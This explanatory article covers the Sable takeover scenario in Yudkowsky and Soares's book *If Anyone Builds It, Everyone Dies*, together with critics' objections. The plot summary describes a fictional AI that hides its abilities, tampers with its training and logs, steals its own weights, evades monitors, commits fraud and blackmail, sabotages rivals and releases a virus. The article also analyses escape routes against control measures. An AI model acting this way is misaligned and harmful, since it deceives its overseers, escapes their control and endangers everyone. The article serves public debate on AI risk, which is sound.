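# The Sable scenario in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

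## The book's argument and the purpose of the story

Sable is a fictional AI model that takes over the world in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published with Little, Brown and Company on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about advanced AI years before today's AI companies existed, and Soares is its president. The book has three parts. In the first, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. The second, chapters 7 to 9, tells the story of Sable. In the third, they explain why they think the engineering problem is beyond present knowledge, and they call for an international treaty to stop the development of such AI.

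"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" argues that if any company or group, anywhere, builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book defines superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning, except on problems where there is little room to beat human performance. It does not claim that present chatbots are superintelligent, and it gives no date.

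Yudkowsky and Soares have expressed somewhat different levels of certainty about extinction on different occasions. Soares told the interviewer Yascha Mounk that it was "the most likely outcome". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. An argument that supports the first claim may fall well short of supporting the second.

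### The argument of Part I

The core of a current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The weights start out random. A training program then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made the right answer more probable, and adjusts it accordingly. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, billions of times. Both training and the finished model run on GPUs, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

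Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers grow AI models rather than design them. Nobody writes down a model's reasoning beforehand or can read it from the weights afterwards. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but could not predict its behaviour from its DNA.

The book next argues that training an AI to succeed produces something that behaves as if it wants to succeed. "Want" here describes behavior, so a chess program that guards its pieces and lays traps "wants" to win, whether or not it feels anything. One of the book's examples is OpenAI's model o1. According to *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025), one of the servers that o1 had to break into during a hacking exercise was not running because the programmers had made a mistake. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

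The argument depends on the model's goals, which the authors think will almost certainly be misaligned, meaning different from the ones its developers intended. Gradient descent rewards outward behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, and once they had modern chemistry they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win human approval might, given enough power, find that drugging people works better than helping them. Or it might have acquired some preference that nobody would have guessed.

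Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject this analogy because evolution can only act through the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This objection seems to weaken the analogy, but it weakens the conclusion less, because fine control over behaviour during training still leaves open what the model will do in situations that training never covered, such as holding real power.

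The book then argues that a superintelligence with other goals could come into conflict with people without hating them. It would want matter and energy that people are using, much as people clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, mostly without ill will toward the orangutans. The AI would win the conflict because it could think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent technology that nobody saw coming. The book compares humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

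### Where the story fits

The story makes this last step concrete. A newly trained model escapes from its developer, Galvanic, and secretly gathers money and hardware, and humanity eventually dies out. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, says that some readers find the danger more real when they can picture a specific path to it, but that the case rests on the arguments of Part I, not on the details of the story. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Lincoln Quirk agrees, without much enthusiasm, and worries that people who find flaws in the plot will think they have answered the whole book.

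The story begins with an AI that has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and thinks better the more machines it runs on. The story may not need the first of these assumptions, and perhaps it needs none of them. A 40-minute video retelling drops all three, and its makers explain in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that scaled-up versions of existing models might be dangerous enough. The book describes how training could have produced Sable's goals, but the writers chose those goals, so they are no evidence that real training goes wrong. The argument for that claim is in Part I.

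The story also makes assumptions about the world around Sable. In a largely favourable review, *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists three "hard steps": all the copies of Sable work together, no rival AI is close to its level, and nobody works out what is happening in time to organise a response. Mowshowitz expects that in reality plenty of people would suspect something, but that their suspicion would not change the outcome much.

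The authors make things harder for Sable than they think necessary. In their notes on Part II, they explain that they made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". They also deliberately slowed the pace. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought readers would not. They chose the near-future setting because it was easier to write.

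### Easy calls, hard calls and Stockfish

According to *Resources for Introduction*, the book's introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", and the status of the story depends on this distinction. A prediction is an easy call if it can be made with confidence and a hard call if nobody can make it that way. Often the same event involves both. Nobody can predict tomorrow's lottery numbers or track the molecules of an ice cube in hot water, but it is safe to say that your ticket will lose and the ice will melt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the date of superintelligence and the route to disaster as hard calls, but the disaster itself as an easy one, on the grounds that almost all routes end there.

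According to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say in the coda to Part II that the techniques that produced Sable, Galvanic's precautions, Sable's strategies and the timing are all illustrations. They present only the ending as a prediction that humanity stands no chance against superintelligent AI if companies and countries keep racing to build it. They compare this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. You can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict its moves, since if you could, you would play as well as it does.

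The authors predict the story's outcome, that everyone dies. They offer the technology in chapter 9, the microscopic factories and the oceans boiled for coolant, as their "actual best guess" within the limits of physics. Someone could think the factories impossible and still accept the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other openings to show that they are not committed to the route the Sable story takes. In the first, a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data could produce a new kind of AI. In the second, progress could stall for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, and people patch each problem as it appears. Things are mostly fine until, one ordinary day, AI systems acting together have become able to push humanity aside.

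The Stockfish comparison illustrates the point about prediction well, but it also includes assumptions it doesn't prove. Confidence in Stockfish comes from an enormous record of games, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Programmers built Stockfish to win, so the comparison takes for granted what the chapters on goals have to establish. Chess also starts from an equal position, whereas humanity would start far ahead, owning all the chips, power stations and laboratories. With enough extra pieces, even a weak player beats a strong one. The story is most useful here, because it offers an account of how a player who begins with nothing might catch up.

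Even easy calls can be wrong. As a reason for hope, the book mentions Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972, when her death would have been a very easy call.

### "One of these plans works"

*Resources for Part II* concedes that any single plot is improbable, because each choice may look plausible alone but it takes only a few to make the whole path very unlikely. So at many obstacles the story lists several plans and continues after one succeeds, without specifying which. For instance, to get a copy of its weights out of Galvanic, Sable might exploit corporate spies or a software vulnerability, or hide the data in legitimate file transfers.

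Some invented numbers show how much having several plans helps. If Sable has to get past six obstacles and has one plan for each, with an even chance of success, it gets past all six about 1.6% of the time. With three independent plans per obstacle, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, and the chance of getting past all six is about 45%. With six plans per obstacle, that chance rises to 91%. If a critic shows that one plan is hopeless in the version with three per obstacle, the total falls from 45% to about 38%, so refuting one plan weakens the argument only a little.

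However, the argument relies heavily on the routes being independent. All three ways of getting the weights out depend on Galvanic not noticing what Sable is doing, so a working monitor would block them all. A failed attempt that raised an alarm would also usually prevent Sable from trying another route. Kraus proposes a defence of this kind, in which small, fast language models continuously read a stronger AI's memories, messages and outputs for signs of malice. Offering several routes is therefore a strong answer to the objection that a particular hack would never work, but a much weaker answer to the objection that somebody would have caught the first attempt.

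### What would count against the argument

A coherent story can show that a route to disaster is conceivable, which is a useful answer to readers who think a program without a body could not hurt anyone. It cannot show that disaster is nearly certain. That is a claim about the proportion of possible futures that end badly, and a single future chosen by two writers who already had the ending in mind cannot establish that proportion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing. More stories would help a little, but the same two people would still be choosing them.

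Yudkowsky and Soares also invite doubters to write their own equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The judgment that these AIs are unrealistic depends on the arguments in Part I, so a refutation has to address those arguments.

The book's claim about goals would be seriously weakened if developers learned to read a model's goals from its weights, or could show that the goals they trained for survive when a model gains new powers. Barnett and colleagues think everyday experience already counts against the claim, because millions of people use AI in situations its training never covered and almost never catch it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly talk from a model is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and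 colleagues answer that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss a colleague's home-made cookies as a poisoning plot, and they call the theory unfalsifiable.

The critics have a point, because the book's website counts bad behaviour, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence for the theory but gives good behaviour little weight against it. This can be defended on the grounds that misconduct that persists despite training is more informative than the good behaviour the training was meant to produce, but anyone who makes that defence should name in advance a result that would change their mind. That result need not be a measurement of a superintelligence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book's argument as a test case for decisions under extreme uncertainty.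 They note that the evidence in such cases may consist of structural and theoretical arguments, which still need to be grounded in fact.

The claim that a superintelligence would win can also be disputed. New weapons might require slow physical experiments that thinking can't replace, or billions of other capable AI agents might stop the superintelligence.

Critics also dispute the premise, from Part III, that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and a time after, when every safeguard must already work. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft. People could not switch these AIs off like a tool, but the AIs would be nowhere near able to conquer the world, and people could learn from the failures of that period. Gradual progress would not by itself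 refute Yudkowsky and Soares, since their own third opening is gradual. The critics would have to show that lessons from weaker models carry over to models that could defeat humanity.

How much a critic has to prove depends on which conclusion is in dispute. If one path in five ended well, extinction would no longer be easy to predict and the title would be wrong, but the case for a treaty might survive. Quirk, who is less persuaded than Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would turn on its makers, wants nobody to build it whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. The same issue came up in an exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that anyone less than 90% confident that everything would go right must put the risk of ruin in double digits. MacAskill answered that the book had not argued for a 10% risk,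 and reported knowing nobody who both put the risk that low and thought a global moratorium was the only remedy.

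## What happens in the story, from an overnight test to human extinction

Chapter 7 opens in the near future, when Galvanic has just finished training Sable, its newest reasoning model. Three features set Sable apart from earlier AIs. It has a long-term memory that lets it retain what it learns. It also performs better when it runs on more machines at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". In a passage that AI in Context quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". Finally, Sable talks in English but does most of its reasoning in vectors, each a list of 16,384 numbers that people cannot read.

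Sable's memory lets it build on what it has already worked out. Parallel scaling means that Sable becomes smarter if it gets more chips. Vector reasoning keeps its plans private. The training method is also new, and nobody at Galvanic knows beforehand what the finished model will be able to do.

### The overnight run

Galvanic tests Sable on a set of hard mathematical problems, running it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs. One is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved when the book came out.

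Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how much thinking this involves. At 100 vectors a second on each GPU, Sable produces 20 million vectors a second, or about 1.15 trillion over the 16-hour night. If each vector is worth one English word, a person who thinks 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day gets through about 70 million words a year and would need roughly 14,000 years to reach a trillion, or about 16,400 years to reach 1.15 trillion. If a vector holds more meaning than a word, the figure is higher.

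The 14,000-year figure measures only quantity, and that much mediocre thinking might not prove anything. But it shows why Galvanic can't just ask an employee to check what Sable was thinking. Two hundred words a minute is close to an ordinary reading speed, so one person would need thousands of years to read even a transcript in plain English. The company has to leave most of the monitoring to other machines.

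Sable puts about 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics and uses the rest of its capacity to acquire knowledge and improve its own thinking. According to SuperSummary, its training on games, deception challenges and complex problems had strengthened this tendency. After an hour, or about a thousand years of human thought on the book's scale, its reasoning has turned into something like a new language. Both its notation and its concepts have changed, much as the concepts of science differ from those of folk belief. During the night, Galvanic's monitoring fails, and Sable influences its own further training so that later copies will share its plans.

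In the book, Sable is working on mathematics when it recognises that it could accomplish more without its constraints. *Early stage goal-directednesss*, an essay by a reader who accepts the book's argument, explains how this could lead to an escape. On this reading, training has given Sable two habits that eventually conflict: not disobeying or escaping, and trying new strategies when it is stuck. More hardware would help with the mathematics, so the assignment itself gives Sable its first reason to escape. Sable needn't have any larger purpose at this point. It examines its goals only once it has more time and resources, and then finds that some of them conflict and that people would not give it what it wants.

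By morning Sable has solved a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it holds the proof back to avoid attention. The engineers like the results and train the model further on the thinking that produced them. A few days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

### Escape and expansion

Once customers start running Sable, the copies on their networks begin to coordinate. Their first aim is independence from Galvanic. Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file that would fit on one large hard drive. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several ways it could do this. Sable then obtains 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and computing capacity diverted from other people's server farms. A central copy runs on these chips day and night, unmonitored, and directs the others.

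Two thousand GPUs is 1% of what Sable had during the test. At the same speed per chip, the central copy would need about 67 days to do as much thinking as Sable did that night, and under the parallel scaling law it would probably think less well too. So Sable has good reason to want more hardware or a better mind.

Sable has trouble making the better mind because it faces the same alignment problem as its makers. Training itself by gradient descent would alter its goals, and a smarter successor with different goals would be no use to it. It also doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand and leave its goals alone. It does manage to build versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field and crippled in other ways, so that they follow orders.

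This limit is one of the ways Yudkowsky and Soares slowed the story down. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay answering one of the book's critics, they wanted humanity to lose control before any "intelligence explosion", a rapid process in which each AI builds a smarter one.

Sable spreads instead of improving itself. Galvanic routinely "distils" its successful models by training smaller, cheaper models to imitate them. Copies of Sable break into Galvanic, replace the weights of the forthcoming Sable-mini with weights Sable designed, and alter the logs to hide the change. When Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, Sable can give everyone on Earth individual attention, keep files on them and decide how to influence each one.

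For the next two months, Sable quietly gathers money and influence. Some copies take remote freelance work, using AI-generated video to pass the interviews. Others befriend lonely people, run scams, or operate social media accounts with human stand-ins. Sable tries to influence lobbyists and social media algorithms, and it supplies criminal organisations with sophisticated tools. It also encourages robotics research, has a human go-between install some advanced robots in a remote barn, and looks for ways into biological laboratories. Much of this is legal, and much of it consists of paying or persuading people to do things that people already do.

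Three months later, Sable's main worry is that somebody else will build an equally capable AI. It ruins rival companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips during manufacturing. This works against most competitors, but Sable cannot reach some military laboratories because their computers are not connected to outside networks.

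### The pandemic and the robots

Sable now aims to weaken people's control over the world, but it still needs people to run the power stations, chip factories and data centres, because there are nowhere near enough robots to take over. If everyone died at this point, Sable would soon stop working. It therefore looks for a disease that would let it decide who survives.

Sable has one of its narrow, obedient versions design a virus, which gets out of a virology institute in San Francisco. Infected people have what seems to be a mild cold. About a month later they develop cancers of twelve different types, and by the time the authorities connect the cancers to the virus, it has spread around the world. Existing drugs work against only eight of the twelve types, and there aren't enough of those drugs.

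Sable-mini can propose a cure tailored to one patient after analyzing that patient's genome for an hour. So people willingly devote every GPU in the world to running it, whereas Sable had needed theft and fraud to get its first 2,000. Researchers also work to make Sable-mini more efficient, and they halve the time per patient within a week.

Six months after the outbreak, 10% of the world's population is dead, which would be more than 800 million people today. AI researchers die in disproportionate numbers because many were at a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, interprets them as Sable's first targets. With so many workers gone, all resistance to automation disappears.

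A year later, the cancers come back in people who had been treated. Factories start making humanoid robots, which take over the jobs of the dead, and more robots appear as more people die. Yudkowsky and Soares then address the reader directly, writing that after another year your AI doctor tells you that you have cancer.

As robots take over human work, Sable gradually loses its reason to keep people alive. During the first wave of cancers, it still needs most of the workforce, and the cures keep those workers alive. By the time the cancers return, a machine can replace each person who dies, so Sable can let the human population shrink without endangering its supply of electricity and chips.

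### Superintelligence and the end

Chapter 9 begins with a shrinking number of people and a growing number of machines keeping the world running. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable fully understands its own mind. For the first time, it can write a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. The new version writes a better one, and Sable rapidly becomes a superintelligence. This intelligence explosion comes long after people have lost control.

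The superintelligence regards robots and nuclear reactors as primitive and starts engineering with molecules. In about a week of fast, parallel experiments, it develops artificial versions of ribosomes, the tiny structures that living cells use to build proteins. The artificial ribosomes can build with stronger chemical bonds, and the superintelligence uses them to make microscopic factories about as strong as diamond, out of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The factories may double as often as once an hour, and at that rate one factory would become nearly 17 million within a day.

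The superintelligence then builds so many fusion reactors that its growth is limited by how quickly it can get rid of heat. It lets the Earth grow hotter and uses the oceans as coolant, boiling them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, but they also describe how people could die as a side effect. If the heat did not kill them, solar collectors covering the ground would destroy the crops, or a swarm of solar panels around the Sun would block the light.

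The superintelligence then converts the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes, and sends the probes to other stars. Alien life there may die before it can develop a civilisation. Aliens far enough away, who have built superintelligences that share their values, survive. But one day they meet a wall of galaxies that Sable's descendants have already claimed, and they wish that Earth had never existed. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, explains that the ending was meant to convey how far beyond one planet the consequences could reach.

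### The missed warnings

People have many chances to notice Sable before the pandemic. Sometimes no alarm reaches them, and sometimes they see a sign but misunderstand it or blame somebody else.

Galvanic's own safeguards are the first that fail to raise an alarm. The company uses other AIs as supervisors, sets honeypots (planted opportunities to misbehave that show whether a model will take them), and has half a dozen techniques for training models not to escape. But it validated those techniques on earlier models, and within an hour Sable no longer thinks the way those models did. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, another page on the book's website, places the company towards the paranoid end of the industry, whereas Kraus finds that it does no real safety testing on Sable. Both descriptions can be true, because Galvanic takes its precautions during training and the overnight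 run, then releases the finished model within days.

At some points in the story, Galvanic makes no decision that could be criticised, because nobody there knows there is anything to decide. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been news everywhere and might have made Galvanic ask what else the model could do, but the engineers see only a good, unremarkable result. Nobody at Galvanic stops the theft of the weights, and because Sable has tampered with the logs, nobody realises that the Sable-mini the company releases isn't the one it trained.

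The misread signs are harder to excuse. Galvanic can tell that Sable is thinking in a new language that its interpreters don't yet understand, but it carries on. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they attribute them to human hackers, a reasonable guess if people were behind every earlier attack on that scale. The sabotage of rival companies would also be hard to recognise, because training runs fail, researchers quarrel with their employers and chips have defects in ordinary times too, and each company would see only its own setbacks.

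The outbreak produces the most direct clue. The police arrest a researcher at the San Francisco institute, who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that would cure several diseases, and that his AI had suggested it. His account is very nearly true, but in the logs his AI, an open-source model, repeatedly warns him against the plan, so he looks like a reckless man making excuses. Chance also plays a part. The person monitoring security is distracted, some neighbours are playing the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, and the researcher attributes his own symptoms to stress. The authorities have a culprit and an explanation, and nobody suspects that an AI acting on its own started the plague, even though it lasts for years.

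Once the cancers appear, even people who correctly suspected Sable could do little about it. Patients depend on Sable-mini for their cures, so switching it off would mean letting them die because of an unproven theory. Many of the researchers best placed to support that theory are already dead. Later, machines that Sable runs do a growing share of the work that keeps everyone else alive.

In an aside that *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares also consider what would happen if the company did catch its AI in time. The company might alert the government, and there might be a big argument in a president's office about whether to have the AI build a smarter one before other countries did. Perhaps the cautious side would win, but then foreign spies would steal a copy of the AI, and more reckless people would run it.

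## What reviewers found implausible, and the replies

Much of the detailed criticism of the Sable story came from people who also fear an AI takeover. They mostly object to how Sable wins, and only some of their objections count against the prediction that everyone would die.

### The jump in ability

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that the book depends on a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes rapidly and sharply from below human ability to above it on most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares give the idea two sentences in their introduction and never explain why they expect it. Collier thinks they need it to support their claim that humanity gets only one try. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, developers can make their mistakes on models too weak to kill anyone. She also thinks progress so far looks continuous, since models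 have improved along fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass almost at once from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent a good while in between.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defends that answer in *Contra Collier on IABIED* by pointing out that in the story, Sable can't improve its own mind much until people have lost control. This is a good reply about self-improvement, but it doesn't cover the jump in capability that comes from training, which makes Sable far more capable than its makers realise on the night they first test it.

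Harms supports the claim that humanity gets only one try by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Existing spacecraft and engineers' knowledge of flying them would help, but there would still be only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone. A weaker AI that tried to take over and failed would teach its developers something, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI that could succeed. A weaker AI might not even try, because a model that is bound to lose gains nothing by scheming, so the first dangerous model could also be the first to scheme seriously. Harms considers this a difficult judgment and agrees that a long, slow period with weaker models would help.

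The two sides disagree mainly about how much of what people learn from weaker models would apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their keepers once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. By contrast, they say, OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong. That record shows that patching works when people survive the failures, but not whether the patches would hold on a model able to overpower the people applying them.

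Users of LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, looked more closely at Sable's first night. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defended the book, though Raemon put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at only about 60%. In the comments, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that too many things surprise Galvanic at once. Its engineers are impressed by some modest theorems from a model that could easily prove the Riemann hypothesis. Greenblatt argued that a company could underrate its own model that badly only if ability had jumped sharply from one model to the next, or if each generation had hidden more of its ability than the last.

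Greenblatt also expected parallel scaling to work badly at first. Galvanic would start with a version that helped only a little but was already worth running on more machines. It would then have to tune and measure the technique before finding a version good enough to produce a model like Sable. In the story, the technique comes as a single breakthrough, and Galvanic releases the model without seriously measuring what it can do.

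Greenblatt guessed roughly that the story was in the top 15% of possible futures for discontinuity, and that *AI 2027* was in the top 35%. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its two endings, AI that has helped to improve itself kills humanity in 2030. On Greenblatt's figures, about one future in seven would contain a jump at least as big as Sable's, so the story's opening is unusual but not absurd.

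Raemon replied that smooth trends are made up of many small jumps. Once a company has shown that a technique works on a small scale, it commonly at least doubles the computing power used for it, and after a few doublings one of those jumps may be too large for the safeguards. Raemon thought parallel scaling was reasonably comparable to the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The story also has no date. If it takes place ten years from now, its progress is slower than in *AI 2027*, and a big step late on an exponential curve may still fit the trend.

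Greenblatt broadly agreed that progress can come in uneven jumps, but still expected a weaker version to appear first. The scenario gives no date, which supports Raemon's argument about speed but does less to explain Galvanic's surprise, since its engineers would know the trend in whatever year they lived, yet they still misjudge Sable. Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument here, but the exchange is about how AI reaches Sable's level of capability. Even if Galvanic learned by morning how capable Sable was, it would still have to decide what to do with it. Greenblatt thought that a steadier path would reduce the risk substantially, but did not claim that it would be safe.

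### A world that earlier AI has barely changed

Greenblatt also complained that nobody in the story seems to have got much out of AI before Sable. Greenblatt estimated that Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis for about $3 million, at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. That figure is too low. Running 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours takes 3.2 million GPU-hours, which at those prices costs between $6.4 million and $12.8 million, although Sable spent only part of the night's capacity on mathematics. The argument still holds at the higher price, because a machine that can settle a famous problem for $13 million would be very useful elsewhere too, and slightly weaker models should have been changing science, business and safety research before it arrived.

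Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, considers the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the danger for general readers, but sees a similar gap in its argument. Even if a superintelligence built with current techniques in a world like today's would kill everyone, the title's claim follows only if the world will still look like today's when superintelligence arrives, or if the changes by then won't matter. Shlegeris takes Yudkowsky and Soares to believe that the changes won't matter, and finds almost nothing in the book to support this. He argues that by then people may have lived with powerful AI for a while, and researchers will be far more used to seeing their models do unintended things with noticeably bad results.

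In November 2026, Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance of misaligned AI making normal life impossible within a year, according to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026).

Kraus makes the same complaint about everyone else, not just researchers. Before superintelligence, people might live through job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism, and their alarm could lead governments to act. In the scenario, there is no meaningful AI regulation, and hundreds of companies adopt Sable without asking much about it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online material that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks it would take another book to assess that claim.

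Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer to the objection that the scenario lacks rival AIs. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage in which they say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until an attack would succeed. Kraus reports that they also argue people wouldn't know how to keep any of these AIs on their side, so the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Kraus suspects that imperfect alignment could still be good enough to prevent a conspiracy on that scale, since a single AI informing on the others might be enough to spoil the plan.

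A harder question is whether weaker AIs could solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. Greenblatt doubted that the book's phrase about current techniques and understanding would still apply after a million AIs, somewhat smarter than people, had each worked on alignment for the equivalent of 100 years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work out of AIs without slowing development first. Greenblatt then suggested that 100,000 AIs working for 20 years, a total of 2 million years instead of 100 million, might be enough to remove most of the risk. Habryka found this less incredible but still disagreed. After working through some examples, Greenblatt expected to end up with a higher estimate of the risk than before.

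Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to solve alignment unaided would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Raemon adds that alignment is a particularly bad task to delegate. A model working on it has to study how to build a smarter version of itself, which would help it improve itself, and how to make that version do what people want, which would help it manipulate them. Raemon can imagine using a few carefully controlled models for this work, but not thousands.

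If Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right, the story's ending is in doubt, because the people able to build a superintelligence would be relying on an understanding of AI very different from today's. The Sable story is little help in deciding whether they are right, because it begins after the years of weaker AI, which have produced only safeguards that fail.

### Fiction where critics wanted evidence

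Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares make too much of their case through stories. Nearly every chapter is fiction or opens with an allegory. In the chapter on why AI would acquire the wrong goals, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about Galvanic training an AI called Mink, but find almost no research on real models. They compare the method to theology because it consists of long chains of reasoning about immensely powerful beings that nobody has observed.

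The critics are also unconvinced by the real incidents on the book's website, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as signs of alien drives. In one, the chatbot Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler". The critics point out that Hitler was human, and they regard the listed behaviour as harmful but rare, and recognisably human. A commenter on the essay replied that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a person with ordinary selfish wishes who became superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster. That seems right, so showing that an AI's drives aren't alien might not make the scenario's ending much less likely.

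Another commenter defended reasoning without experiments because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable. If a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, a future model might work it out too. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial. This is a fair defence of theory, but the book's title is justified only by near certainty, and it is much easier to show by theory that deception could happen than that it almost certainly will.

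The newsletter Transformer's *Book Review* makes almost the opposite complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares use too little of the growing body of experiments in which their fears have begun to come true. A reader replied that a 233-page book can't cover everything and that the online resources cover more of this work.

Collier points out that in 2006, when Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, he already expected it to end up with alien values. Since he reached the same conclusion about a completely different kind of machine, Collier argues, his argument can't depend much on the fact that engineers now grow AI models. Collier advises readers who want the real case to look in Yudkowsky's old blog posts.

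All this concerns the ending, which depends on what a real model would want.

### Drama and physical obstacles

The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers, but thought the takeover story sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", in a passage that Raemon quotes. Alexander wasn't sure how much of this was a literary failure and how much came from different assumptions. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes "fantasy-novel flourishes" that make the authors look less competent, a serious problem for people asking for drastic policies. According to Wennerberg, the technology critic Paris Marx dismisses AI apocalypse scenarios in general as a science-fiction storyline that makes companies' products sound powerful and distracts from more ordinary harms. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is less concerned with style and argues that the only question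 that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct.

Raemon thinks Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about the least science-fictional story that could include a superintelligence. Raemon argues that every serious forecast sounds strange, because either trends that have held for centuries stop for no clear reason, or they continue and produce a world nobody has intuitions about. Greenblatt replied that this does not address the relevant moderates, who also expect AI to take off. Alexander, for example, helped write *AI 2027*, which Greenblatt found more plausible than the Sable story.

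The Sable scenario and *AI 2027* differ in how the AIs gain power. In *AI 2027*, people willingly hand over much of it because they believe they are in a race with China and want the economic benefits. Raemon reads the Sable story as an answer to the next question, whether an AI could still win if nobody handed it anything. Winning that way takes more steps, which makes the story more dramatic. Collier prefers *AI 2027* in one respect, because several competing AIs grow stronger over years and people get plenty of chances to catch them. Harms replies that the competition mostly makes the race worse, and that Galvanic also gets chances to catch Sable.

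*AI 2027* has an ending no less extreme than the Sable scenario's. Wennerberg quotes the passage in which the AI quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Raemon suspects this ending would sound about as outlandish as the Sable story if it were told in more detail.

Kaveh (2026), a physicist and writer of hard science fiction, complains in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that preparing a synchronised global attack in secret would be logistically impossible. Kaveh also thinks that chess, where it is safe to assume the cleverer player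 will find a way to win, is a bad guide to a physical world full of friction and bottlenecks.

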